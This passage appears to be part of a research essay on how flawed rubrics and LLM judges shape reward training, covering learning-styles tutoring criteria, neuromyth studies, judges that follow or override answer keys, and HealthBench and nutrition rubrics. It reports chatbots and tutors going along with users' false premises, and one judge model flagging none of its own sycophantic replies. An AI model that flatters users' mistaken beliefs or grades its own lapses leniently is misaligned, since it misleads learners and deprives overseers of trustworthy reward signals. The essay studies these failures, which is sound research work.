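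The models' adaptivity scores did not differ significantly between strong, intermediate and weak learners. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models teach everyone the same way. The inference is shaky, since a tutor that adapted perfectly would also score equally well with all three groups. The criteria are more useful here than the result. A small edit, from "adapts to the student's learning style" to "builds on what the student already knows", replaces a disputed premise with a better one.

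*TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws its criteria from published case studies of students who refuse tasks, lose attention or become distressed. Its pipeline extracts what the teachers did and how it turned out. Interventions that worked become criteria, and those that failed become examples of what to avoid. The benchmark has 923 dialogues, drawn from 300 papers. An answer succeeds if it meets at least one criterion, yet the best of 11 models, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in only 55.8% of cases.

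In one of these cases, a student with language difficulties read "5 times more" as an instruction to add. The documented solution was to use simpler words, such as "double" and "triple". The models instead corrected the answer, explained multiplication or asked the student why he had added. These are ordinary good tutoring responses, but this student needed simpler wording. A general personalization criterion might well have scored those responses highly.

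Case studies are not controlled experiments, however. A teacher may credit an intervention for an improvement that would have happened anyway, and a teacher who believes in learning styles may credit the picture cards. The pipeline would turn that report into a criterion like any other. The human reviewers of *TutorCaseBench* rated how faithful the rubrics were to the source papers, giving them 2.69 out of 3 on average, but did not check whether the interventions work in general. Each criterion does come with a rationale and can be traced to identifiable papers, so someone who doubts it can look up the case and see how strong the evidence was. "Personalization" in EduBench and EduAlign can't be traced this way, and a developer who wanted to know why a tutor keeps drawing pictures for visual learners would have to work backward from the scores.

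## When a rubric conflicts with what the judge knows

Current language models were trained on plenty of criticism of learning styles. A model grading the tutoring answers might therefore recognize that "adapts to the student's learning style" rests on a doubtful claim, and withhold the points. That would protect training without anyone having to build a safeguard, but only if the model rejects the theory and grades accordingly even when its instructions assume the theory is true.

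### Knowing a myth and objecting to it

Richter, Spitzer and colleagues measured both abilities in three free chatbots: ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 (*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths*, 2025). They used 20 neuromyths and 16 true statements about the brain, mostly from the 2012 survey in which nearly all teachers believed in learning styles.

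Each myth appeared in four versions. The first asked directly whether the statement was true, and the chatbot had to answer "correct", "incorrect" or "do not know". The second was a request a teacher might type, which assumed the myth without stating it. For learning styles, the teacher asked for teaching resources to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". The third version added a request for an answer based on scientific evidence, and the fourth asked the chatbot to "explicitly correct unsupported assumptions". Two raters each entered every prompt seven times, in a new chat each time, for 14 runs per chatbot. They counted a reply to a teacher's request as an error if it gave no hint that the assumption was wrong.

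| Errors on the 20 myths | Asked directly | Teacher's request | Request, plus "scientific evidence" | Request, plus "correct unsupported assumptions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 27% | 65% | 56% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 66% | 64% | 21% |
| Gemini | 26% | 51% | 36% | 14% |

When asked directly, the chatbots did better than teachers, who get 40–60% of such items wrong in most surveys. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found the same for myths from popular psychology. But the chatbots' error rates roughly doubled or more when a teacher's request assumed the myth. So in many cases the chatbots could identify a myth but still helped the teacher act on it.

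Asking for evidence made little difference to ChatGPT and DeepSeek, though it cut Gemini's errors by 15 points. A likely reason is that such a request tells a chatbot to support its advice, and there is real research in favor of teaching with diagrams. It doesn't tell the chatbot to question what the teacher wants. The instruction to correct unsupported assumptions does. With it, ChatGPT and DeepSeek made slightly fewer errors than when asked directly, and Gemini made about half as many. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this version also kept the sentence about evidence. In their own summary, Moeller and Spitzer (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?*, say that it did.)

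The true statements produced the same pattern. Richter and colleagues turned each one into a request that assumed the opposite. For example, the fact that the two halves of the brain always work together became a request for art activities that use only the right half. Errors rose from 6–17% on the direct questions to 58–70% on the requests, and fell to 3–16% with the correcting instruction.

Every request in the study contained a false assumption, so a chatbot that objected to everything would have had a perfect score. The instruction made chatbots object more often, but the study did not test whether they would also start objecting to sound assumptions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) gives evidence that this risk is real, reporting that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general.

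The rates are also averages over 20 myths, so they don't show how the chatbots did on learning styles alone. All three consistently accepted one myth, that exercises in coordinating movement and perception improve literacy, even when asked about it directly. If a judge shares the rubric's mistake, the two won't conflict, and no wording of the judge's prompt is likely to help much.

### Newer models

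The chatbots in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old. The most similar tests of newer models cover other misconceptions, and they suggest that the problem has shrunk in some models but has not gone away.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) measures how factual accuracy varies with how strongly a question assumes a claim, on a five-level scale. With reasoning off, the open model Qwen 3 8B fell from 68.0% at the lowest level to 61.6% at the highest. With reasoning on, it fell only from 68.2% to 67.3%. But OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B lost about 15 points whether it reasoned or not. A newer model isn't necessarily more resistant to a user's suggestions either. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models. In 6.2% of cases, GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had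 mentioned, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. In each dialogue, a student states a misconception from a school subject, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back by using advanced jargon, citing class notes or asking not to be told they are wrong. Each tutor gave in and endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of the test dialogues. This figure can't be compared with the 51–66% for the older chatbots, because these students stated their mistake openly instead of building it into a request.

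The same two models also graded the tutors' replies, which makes this study more relevant to AI judges than the others. Claude flagged about 14% of each tutor's replies as giving in. GPT-5.2 flagged 5.3% of Claude's replies and none of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements between the judges and decided that in 520 of them the tutor had given in. They set the threshold for "giving in" themselves, and a more lenient reader might accept some of these replies as tactful corrections. Even so, if GPT-5.2's verdicts had been used as a reward, training would not have penalized any of its own lapses. GPT-5.2 graded this way even though it had been told to look for endorsed misconceptions, and a judge with a learning-styles criterion is told to reward one.

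### From assistant to judge

Richter and colleagues tested chatbots, so applying their result to judges is an inference. We have good reason to expect judges to object even less often. A chatbot helping a teacher can supply the diagrams and add a warning about learning styles. A judge only has to decide whether the criterion is met, and any doubts about the theory in its explanation don't affect the reward.

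Richter and colleagues, however, attribute the chatbots' silence mainly to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user believes. A judge has no teacher to please, so it might be less sycophantic. Researchers could test this by giving judges criteria with false premises, recording their verdicts, and separately asking them whether the premises are true.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

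In a related experiment, judges graded against reference answers likely to conflict with their own knowledge. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference answers with false ones. For the question of who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup, the correct answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A plausible swap changed it to Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and a random swap changed it to Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

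Each question had one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference. Thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families graded both answers against each reference. Their only task was to compare an answer with the reference provided, so a judge that followed its instructions would accept "Joyce John II" whenever that was the reference. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted an answer that matched a swapped reference.

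| Judge | General questions, random swap | General questions, plausible swap | Science questions, random swap | Science questions, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 71% | 14% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 81% | 32% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 51% | 96% | 15% | 82% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 98% | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

With the original references, GPT-4o accepted about 95% or more of the matching answers, so it could do the task. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, judges graded almost as accurately as with the originals. This is strong evidence that the failures were caused by conflict between the reference and the judge's own answer. The failures were also worse when the swapped name was famous and when the question concerned a fact that never changes, which suggests that judges depart from the reference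 most often where their own knowledge is strongest.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists in more capable models. Their results for GPT-5 don't fit this well, since its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. *Task Matters* (2025), which also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge as a judge, suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, based on GPT-5.2's behavior on other tasks. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence, and it suggests that the problem is smaller in stronger models.

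Training a model to reason probably helps, judging by the two versions of Qwen-3-30B, but telling GPT-4o to reason step by step did not reliably help. It narrowed the accuracy gap for plausible swaps but widened the gap for random swaps on science questions from 49 points to 66. In one example, the reference and the answer being graded both named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that "the reference entity is incorrect" and marked the answer wrong.

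A smaller reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, behaved differently. On science questions with random swaps, it accepted 93% of the answers that matched the false reference, but it also accepted the true answer in 76% of cases, even though that answer no longer matched. A judge like this would partly protect a policy in training, because when it credits both answers, their rewards are equal and neither gains an advantage.

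Developers usually want a judge to follow instructions as GPT-5 does. But a judge that passes "Joyce John II" because the key requires it can hardly be relied on to withhold points that a rubric awards for learning styles. This is a guess, because trivia differs from teaching theories. Still, GPT-5's behavior suggests that judges will protect training less from flawed rubrics as they get better at following instructions.

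### Requirements that nobody wrote

Judges can also depart from a rubric by adding to it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 human verdicts on whether a research report or coding session met a particular criterion, and compared 18 models' verdicts with them. The best judges scored 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding, with met and unmet criteria weighted equally. The researchers read the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. One was "requirement expansion", in which a judge demands something the criterion doesn't, such as particular wording or an unrequested explanation. The other was giving credit for partial evidence.

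GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required in coding sessions but was fairly lenient with research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse. On average, the three leading judges' errors overlapped by only 16% for reports and 21% for coding, so a second judge from another company might catch many of these added requirements.

When a rubric is incomplete, the judge may have to add an assumption of its own. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, describe two answers about how to get to campus. One names two travel options and their cost, and the other recommends a single option in a few words. If the rubric values choice, cost information, a clear recommendation and brevity without ranking them, it doesn't determine a winner. A judge that picks one must have assumed that some of these qualities matter more. In a test of 400 such conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol left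 that assumption unstated 29.8% of the time.

Pan and colleagues also gave judges an explicit rule against choosing a winner in these conflicts. Six open models without reasoning broke the rule in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases. Three models with reasoning broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments on a related test. Reasoning makes judges much better at applying a rule they have been given, but it doesn't let them determine what the writer of an incomplete rubric intended.

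These added assumptions concern priorities, not facts about learning. But a judge could also assume, without saying so, that a vague criterion about tailoring refers to learning styles.

### Two opposite failures

A judge can apply a premise that it would reject if asked, or it can override a sound rubric with a mistaken belief of its own. In both cases the rubric and the judge's knowledge conflict, and the wrong one wins:

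| | Judge follows the rubric | Judge follows its own belief |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric is mistaken | Rewards the folk theory | Protects the policy |
| The judge is mistaken | Grades correctly | Punishes good answers |

A judge that knows the evidence for matching is weak but still awards the learning-style points is an example of the failure at the top left. The failure at the bottom right could happen when a science rubric includes a recent discovery that the judge's training data didn't cover. The judge fails answers that mention the discovery, and the policy learns to leave it out.

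Lee and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4o from overriding the key by telling it that the key might differ from its own knowledge and that it must grade only by the key. For random swaps on science questions, the accuracy gap shrank from 49 points to 34. For plausible swaps, it shrank by 2 points or less on every collection. So the instruction helps somewhat when judges override sound rubrics. But with a learning-styles criterion, the same instruction would require the judge to ignore the only knowledge that could protect the policy.

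A little algebra shows why this trade-off is easy to miss. Let *p* be the share of conflicts in which the rubric is the mistaken party, and *f* the share in which the judge follows the rubric. If *f* is the same for both kinds of conflict, the share that the judge gets wrong is

$$E = p\,f + (1-p)(1-f)$$

Suppose the rubric is mistaken in 20 of 100 conflicts, and the judge follows it 60% of the time. The judge then wrongly follows the rubric in 12 cases and wrongly overrides it in 32, for a total of 44 errors. If a stricter prompt raises that rate to 90%, the judge wrongly follows the rubric in 18 cases and wrongly overrides it in 8. Total errors fall to 26, so the new prompt looks like a clear success, even though the judge now rewards false premises 50% more often.

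Following the rubric more often reduces the judge's total errors as long as the rubric is right in more than half of the conflicts. That is probably true of a carefully checked answer key. It is much less likely for criteria about teaching, where the conflicts may arise because the rubric's author believed something that the research doesn't support.

The instruction to correct unsupported assumptions, by contrast, would probably make a judge more willing to refuse points for learning styles, but also more willing to refuse points that an answer deserves. If it lowered *f* to 30% for all premises, the judge in the example would reward only 6 false premises but override 56 sound ones. The instruction would be worth using if judges objected mainly to bad premises, but the study by Richter and colleagues can't show whether they do, because it included no requests with sound premises. A developer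 could avoid much of this trade-off by asking a model about each criterion's premise before training and having the judge apply only the criteria that pass. The results from the study's direct questions suggest that this check would catch many myths, but far from all.

Relying on the judge to object during training is also weak because occasional objections don't cancel the reward. In the tutoring example, two of eight equally good answers invoked the learning style, and each had an advantage of +1.73. Suppose the judge randomly refuses the points to each of these two answers half the time. A quarter of the time it credits both, and each still gets +1.73. Half the time it credits only one, which gets +2.65 while the other gets −0.38. In the remaining quarter it credits neither, and the group provides no training signal. The average advantage for invoking the learning style is then +1.00,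 only about 42% lower than if the judge never objected.

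## Nutrition advice and physician-written health rubrics

Most reviews of learning styles reach similar conclusions, so a developer who doubts a learning-styles criterion can look up the evidence. Nutrition criteria are harder to check, because popular belief, official guidance and research can all differ, and official guidance sometimes changes while models trained on the old version are still in use. Developers have also put great effort into turning health experts' judgments into rewards.

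### Refuted beliefs and open questions

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on steering a model's internal activity toward truthful answers, includes test questions about nutrition with reference answers. One reference answer is that you cannot burn fat in one area with targeted exercise. Another is that the evidence on whether breakfast matters more than other meals is "inconclusive". The unsteered model recommended abdominal exercises for belly fat and called breakfast the most important meal of the day. After steering, it no longer recommended the abdominal exercises but repeated the claim about breakfast word for word.

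That model is long out of date, but the two reference answers call for different criteria. A rubric can safely take points off for the claim about abdominal exercises. For breakfast, it would be a mistake to reward either "explains that breakfast is the most important meal" or the opposite claim. A criterion that fits the evidence would reward telling the user that the question is unsettled.

Detox diets combine sensible food with a doubtful explanation. *GEM-Bench* (2025), a test of advertising inside chatbot answers, includes a sample answer that recommends "detox meals" to help the body eliminate toxins. It suggests a spinach smoothie, a chicken salad and baked salmon, then promotes a seven-day cleansing kit. The answer assumes that the body needs a special diet to clear toxins, but the liver and kidneys already do this. It names no toxin and gives no evidence. A criterion such as "offers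 a practical detox plan" would reward the premise and the product promotion along with the food.

### Saturated fat and the new US guidelines

For decades, US dietary guidelines told people to limit saturated fat, which comes largely from meat, butter and full-fat dairy, and to choose lower-fat milk and yogurt. The 2025–2030 edition, released in January 2026, still limits saturated fat to less than 10% of daily calories but now encourages full-fat dairy, according to Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026). It also lists butter and beef tallow alongside olive oil as cooking options and calls for more research on which fats best support long-term health. "We are ending the war on saturated fats," Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at the launch.

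Following all of this advice at once is hard. On 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit comes to about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21 grams, which leaves almost nothing for meat or cheese. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* raises the same objection. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* supports the stricter advice on added sugar but notes that the new food pyramid prominently features steak, full-fat milk and butter.

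Other reactions varied. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* lists statements from the American Heart Association, which said in its headline that the guidelines "underscore importance of healthy eating", and the American Society for Nutrition, which called for "strong science" in national guidance. The advocacy group CSPI objected that the government had rejected more than half of its own advisory committee's recommendations and relied on a separate scientific report. The Wisconsin page adds that the extra reviewers worked without public meetings or comment. AgFunderNews' *New US dietary guidelines elevate meat and full-fat dairy, ignite protein debate* reports that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins presented the guidelines as a way to support farmers and ranchers.

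This doesn't prove that the new dairy advice is wrong. The government and these critics both still accept the 10% limit, and they disagree mainly about which foods to emphasize. But a change in this guideline is weak evidence that the science has changed.

Rubrics can keep old advice after the guidelines change. *NutriOrion* (2026), a system that writes personal nutrition plans, appeared a month after the new guidelines. Raters evaluate whether its plans are balanced across food groups, using a form that gives "low-fat dairy" as an example. Nobody is known to have trained a model on this form. If someone did, following the new official advice could lower a plan's score.

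A rubric can also misapply an undisputed limit. *FAM-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell which dishes suit people with specific health conditions. Its first labeling rules failed every dish that got at least 10% of its energy from saturated fat, although the official limit applies to a whole day's food. After seven nutrition professionals reviewed the rules, the researchers changed them so that such a dish can be rated neutral at best and fails only if it contains at least 6.7 grams of saturated fat, a third of the daily value. A 500-calorie dish with 6 grams of saturated fat, which supplies about 11% of its energy, would have failed under the old rule but could be neutral under the new one.

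### How HealthBench turns medical judgment into points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, covers far more of medicine. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties worked on it. A language model generated most of the 5,000 conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and physicians then wrote more than 48,000 criteria. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports that about 86% of the rubric entries apply to only one conversation. The rest come from 34 "consensus" criteria, which physicians wrote in advance and attached to a conversation if at least two thirds of them considered the criterion relevant.

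Each criterion carries up to 10 points. The score is calculated as in Rao and Callison-Burch, with penalties subtracted and the total divided by the positive points alone. Assigning these points requires medical judgment, and *GAPS* (2025), which proposes an alternative, objects that HealthBench has no transparent basis for ranking one item above another.

In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding mother who takes an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. Under the rubric, an answer loses 9 points if it "recommends increasing caffeine intake while breastfeeding" and gains 5 if it "suggests using caffeine to help counteract drowsiness". An answer that suggested an extra cup of coffee would meet both criteria and lose a net 4 points. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and found several such contradictions, which they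 attribute to merging different physicians' criteria without reconciling them. They resolved this one by specifying that about 200–300 mg of caffeine a day, or two to three cups of coffee, has little effect on breast milk.

Some criteria have a doubtful premise. In a conversation about an herbal mixture, an answer earns 2 points if it "provides a concise answer that an unknown herb mix can cure migraines". This looks like a slip, because another criterion in the same rubric gives 10 points for denying that the mixture is a certain cure. Hisada and colleagues changed the 2 points to a penalty. They also list a 5-point criterion that treats low mineral levels as a cause of leg cramps, a claim with questionable evidence. The cramp criterion is closer to a folk theory, since it sounds like ordinary medical advice and a physician could easily write it in good faith.

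More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics rather than from translation or differences between countries. They worked on a small, selected part of HealthBench, so their examples show that it contains doubtful premises but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Physicians who agree and physicians who are right

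OpenAI also asked physicians to grade answers against the consensus criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. In most cases two physicians graded the same answer on the same criterion, and the graders split in 22.5% of cases. (OpenAI itself reported agreement of 55–75%, apparently on a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.)

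The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people giving that verdict at random at the same rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 82% was specific to the case and couldn't be traced to either the physician or the criterion. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked information that a follow-up question could have supplied, but they did not rise when the medical question itself was uncertain. Developers therefore can't rely on split verdicts to identify contested medical questions.

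*Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) shows that the same agreement scores can fit very different levels of accuracy. It examines 5,105 answers that two physicians and GPT-4.1, HealthBench's judge, had each checked for factual errors. The physicians disagreed with each other on 1,258 answers, and all three gave the same verdict on 3,380. If those unanimous verdicts were all correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be anywhere from 66%, if it was wrong on every other answer, to 100%, if it was right on every other answer. The physicians' accuracy would be 88% in the first case and 79% in the second.

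### Anchoring the reward in guidelines

Traditional rankings of medical evidence put expert opinion at the bottom, below trials and systematic reviews. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward based on expert opinion, such as one using HealthBench's rubrics, risks turning regional biases and individual physicians' habits into rules. They expect the most damage in poorer countries, because local guidelines there often differ from those the rubric writers know and because HealthBench has few questions about neglected tropical diseases.

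One proposal is to link each criterion to a clinical practice guideline and record which version it came from. The guidelines should include systematic reviews and ratings under GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use to rate how certain the evidence is. GRADE has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Much of the evidence on nutrition starts at low because the long-term effects of diet are hard to study in trials. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or too few participants, and they can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The panel then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or conditional.

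Mutisya and colleagues also want scores to depend on the strength of the evidence. A developer could multiply a criterion's points by 1 when certainty is high and by 0.25 when it is very low, which would reduce a weakly supported 4-point criterion to 1 point. This would help when answers differ on several criteria, but not when they differ only on the weakly supported one, because GRPO's normalization would then cancel out its weight. Dropping criteria below a set level of certainty would avoid this problem.

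Rubrics can also reward answers for reporting how certain the evidence is. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarize clinical evidence, builds every rubric from a template that includes the estimated effect and its certainty. Some rubrics also include a criterion on why reviewers downgraded the evidence. Physicians are still reviewing the rubrics. Under a template like this, "the evidence on breakfast is inconclusive" could earn points that a confident recommendation would miss.

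### What guidelines can't settle

Linking rubrics to guidelines may change less than Mutisya and colleagues hope, because physicians already rely on guidelines when they write criteria. Kaul and Khurshid checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test built on conversations with clinicians. They found that guidelines or similar documents supported 881 criteria, about 86% of those that concern clinical facts or decisions, and contradicted 28. They report that physicians follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time in everyday practice. Some of the departures reflect outdated knowledge, but some may reflect good reasons to treat a particular patient differently.

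One of their examples concerns an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, a heart drug, and the furosemide she took for it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she recovered well. OpenEvidence, an AI service that bases its answers on medical literature and guidelines, recommended more furosemide. Guidelines don't usually cover a chain of side effects like this one. They also take years to write and are rarely updated, so a reward tied to them can lag behind the research.

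Mutisya and colleagues anticipate part of this problem and propose a "contextual override" that would let the score depart from the guideline when circumstances require. Someone would still have to decide when to use it, which brings back expert opinion. Kaul and Khurshid would rather train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. That is a better standard where such records exist, but it would be slow for diet, whose effects on the heart can take decades to appear.

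Guidelines also differ between countries. The rubric for a HealthBench conversation in Brazilian Portuguese about chest pain gives 9 points for telling the user to call the local emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the rubric into Japanese without adapting it and graded 54 answers from 18 models. None earned the 9 points, but 48 did when the rubric listed Japan's emergency number, 119, instead. American blood-pressure categories in a Japanese rubric are harder to notice than a foreign emergency number because they look like plain medical facts. Across the whole test, adapting the rubrics barely changed the models' average scores or ranking, so a developer who checked only those results would miss the errors.

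A reward tied to the current US dietary guidelines would have favored low-fat milk in December 2025 and full-fat milk a month later, after a new edition came out of a process that many nutrition scientists criticized. Criteria based on the new edition could also contradict each other, like the two about caffeine, if one rewarded staying under 10% saturated fat and another rewarded recommending whole milk and butter. With a record of versions, a developer could at least see that a new edition had changed the reward, but would still have to decide which advice to follow.

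### One criterion, thousands of questions

Physicians' time is expensive, so two projects have tried to reuse their judgments. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 7,034 medical questions, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer, and they were unanimous 55% of the time. GPT-5.1 was given the majority's choice and drafted 7 to 20 criteria, which one physician revised and another checked. If the majority had preferred an answer because of a shared belief, GPT-5.1 could easily have made that belief a criterion.

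The physicians spent 632 hours on this work, about five and a half minutes per question. That may be enough time to notice a dangerous dose, but hardly enough to look up the research on minerals and leg cramps.

Lyu and colleagues next condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles. Software grouped similar criteria, and GPT-5.1 rewrote each group as one sentence, reducing about 60 criteria to one in each round. Physicians edited the results. This should remove many individual quirks, because one physician's odd belief is a single item among dozens, but a belief that many physicians share can fill a whole group and get its own sentence.

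The instructions to GPT-5.1 for this step include "remove hedging". Removing hedges makes a criterion easier to check, but it can also delete the only sign that the evidence is weak. For example, "mentions that cutting saturated fat may help some patients" could become "advises cutting saturated fat". Some of the final principles require a model to admit uncertainty, but the published example concerns facts about a patient that only an examination or test can establish, so a model can follow that principle and still present a weak theory as settled.

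Lyu and colleagues then used the principles to write rubrics for 16,872 new questions, with an average of 22.9 principles matched to each. Each principle therefore matched about 3,200 questions on average.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to HealthBench's own criteria for tasks that involve health data. They grouped similar criteria and cleaned up the groups by hand to produce 29 general criteria. For each question, a language model rates each criterion's relevance and selects about 11 or 12. The table compares how widely a single criterion applies in each system.

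| Type of criterion | Number of criteria | Average reach of one criterion |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, written for one question | more than 48,000 | 1 question in 5,000 |
| HealthBench, consensus | 34 | about 240 questions in 5,000 (5%) |
| ClinAlign principle | 119 | about 3,200 questions in 16,872 (19%) |
| Health-SCORE criterion | 29 | about 40% of questions |

A mistaken belief about leg cramps affects one conversation if it is in a HealthBench rubric, but could affect thousands if it is in a ClinAlign principle. GPT-5.1 turns the matched principles into 7 to 20 criteria per question, so some never become separate criteria. Both teams trained models this way and raised their scores on HealthBench, but physicians wrote that test too, so it could reward the same mistake.

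Generalizing can also create new errors. Health-SCORE's criterion 21 reads, "The answer should provide a combination therapy." The original criterion was probably sound for patients who needed more than one drug, but the general version omits that condition. The model that selects the criteria considers only their relevance, so it could apply this one to a patient who needs a single drug. Every selected criterion also counts equally, which discards any low weight a physician may have given a minor or doubtful item. Yang and colleagues warn that their criteria may propagate or amplify biases in the original rubrics.

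Criterion 24 requires answers to follow "the latest clinical guidelines" but doesn't specify an edition, so the judge has to rely on its training data. For a question about milk, a judge whose training data ended in 2025 would probably reward low-fat advice, while a newer judge might reward full-fat advice. A developer who upgraded the judge could reverse which advice is rewarded without changing the rubric.

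Reusing principles does make careful checking practical. Spending an hour on the evidence behind each of ClinAlign's 119 principles would take less than a fifth of the time physicians spent on the original rubrics, and each correction would apply to every question that uses the principle.

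## Management theories in business and hiring rubrics

A developer who doubts a health criterion can look for a clinical guideline that rates the evidence behind it, but no body issues such guidelines for management. Consultants and managers now write rubrics for AI models too, and the research on three ideas they might draw on varies widely in quality and results.

### The growth-share matrix

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) matrix sorts a company's products by how fast their market is growing and by their market share relative to competitors. The usual advice is to invest in products that are high on both, called Stars, and to put no new money into products that are low on both, called Dogs. Washington State University still teaches the matrix in an online textbook, which calls it useful for investment decisions because it assumes that market share and profitability are closely related.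 The textbook also advises managers to use their own judgment.

*Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making* (Armstrong and Brodie, 1994) tested whether the matrix misleads people. Over five years, 1,015 students and managers in six countries each chose one of two investments for a company whose stated goal was to maximize profits. An invention for Digits, a Dog, would cost $1.5 million and save $500,000 a year for ten years. An advertising campaign for Sunbars, a Star, would cost $1.8 million and bring in only $1.5 million over the same ten years. At a discount rate of 12%, the invention gains about $1.3 million in today's money and the campaign loses about $0.8 million.

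Participants received a description of the matrix, a description of net present value (the standard way to compare investments over time) or no extra information:

| Information provided | Participants | Chose the losing investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 45% |
| BCG matrix | 296 | 64% |
| Net present value | 232 | 37% |

Armstrong and Brodie assigned the descriptions at random, so the 19-point difference between the first two groups is good evidence that the matrix made decisions worse. They also report that 87% of the people who used the matrix in their analysis chose the losing investment, compared with 15% of those who calculated profits. That comparison is weaker evidence because people picked their own method, and those who calculated profits may already have been better at finance.

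To check whether participants simply assumed they were supposed to use whatever handout they got, Armstrong and Brodie gave 40 middle managers both the matrix and a profit-based method. Of these managers, 60% still chose the losing investment, about the same share as in a group that saw only the matrix.

Defenders describe the matrix as a starting point for discussion, and one of its own developers warned that it can mislead. They also argue that managers' unaided judgment is poor, as the 45% in the table suggests, and that a matrix might stop a powerful executive from spending heavily on a dying division. The experiment can't rule this out, because it tested only one case, in which the matrix gave bad advice. Armstrong and Brodie tried to devise a case in which it would help, and challenged colleagues to do the same, but nobody succeeded. Their results show that people will follow the matrix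 when it is plainly wrong, but not how often it is wrong in practice.

Belief in the matrix was much stronger than the evidence for it. When Armstrong and Brodie surveyed MBA students at four universities, 66% of 175 thought it would improve decisions in certain circumstances, and only 5% thought it would make them worse. None could cite an empirical study, and most gave a textbook or an instructor as their reason. The survey is more than 30 years old and covers students, so it can't show what today's consultants believe. Researchers could easily ask language models the same questions and also give them requests that assume the matrix works. The neuromyth results suggest that a model might criticize the matrix when asked about it directly but still apply it without comment when a manager wants a recommendation.

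### Forced ranking

Forced ranking requires managers to fit their employees' ratings to a fixed distribution. General Electric made the practice famous in the 1980s, when it rated 20% of its staff as top performers and 70% as average, and fired the remaining 10%. Its chief executive, Jack Welch, wanted to stop managers from inflating ratings and to motivate people to work harder.

Bond (2025), in *Cut to the Curve*, studied 6,740 employees of a pharmaceutical company that tried to limit top ratings to 20% of its staff. Managers nominated about 26%, and senior executives then downgraded 14% of the nominees to "Solid", the rating that most employees received. The downgraded employees were at least 34% more likely to quit than the nominees who kept their top rating, even though the two groups had similar ratings the year before and managers often gave the downgraded employees larger bonuses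 to make up for the lost recognition.

This is close to a natural experiment, but the executives did not choose at random. They downgraded more people on teams with several nominees, and Bond adjusts for this. A larger limitation is that the study covers only the cutoff at the top. The company did not strictly enforce its lowest ratings, so the results provide little evidence about firing the bottom 10%. They also don't show whether the hope of a top rating made other employees work harder.

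Defenders of forced grading believe it improves performance, and laboratory experiments give them some support. In one, workers produced about 6–12% more when supervisors had to spread out their grades, but forced grading did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other. Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021), in *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration*, found that forced grading made people faster at a card-sequencing task when they worked alone and slower when they worked in teams.

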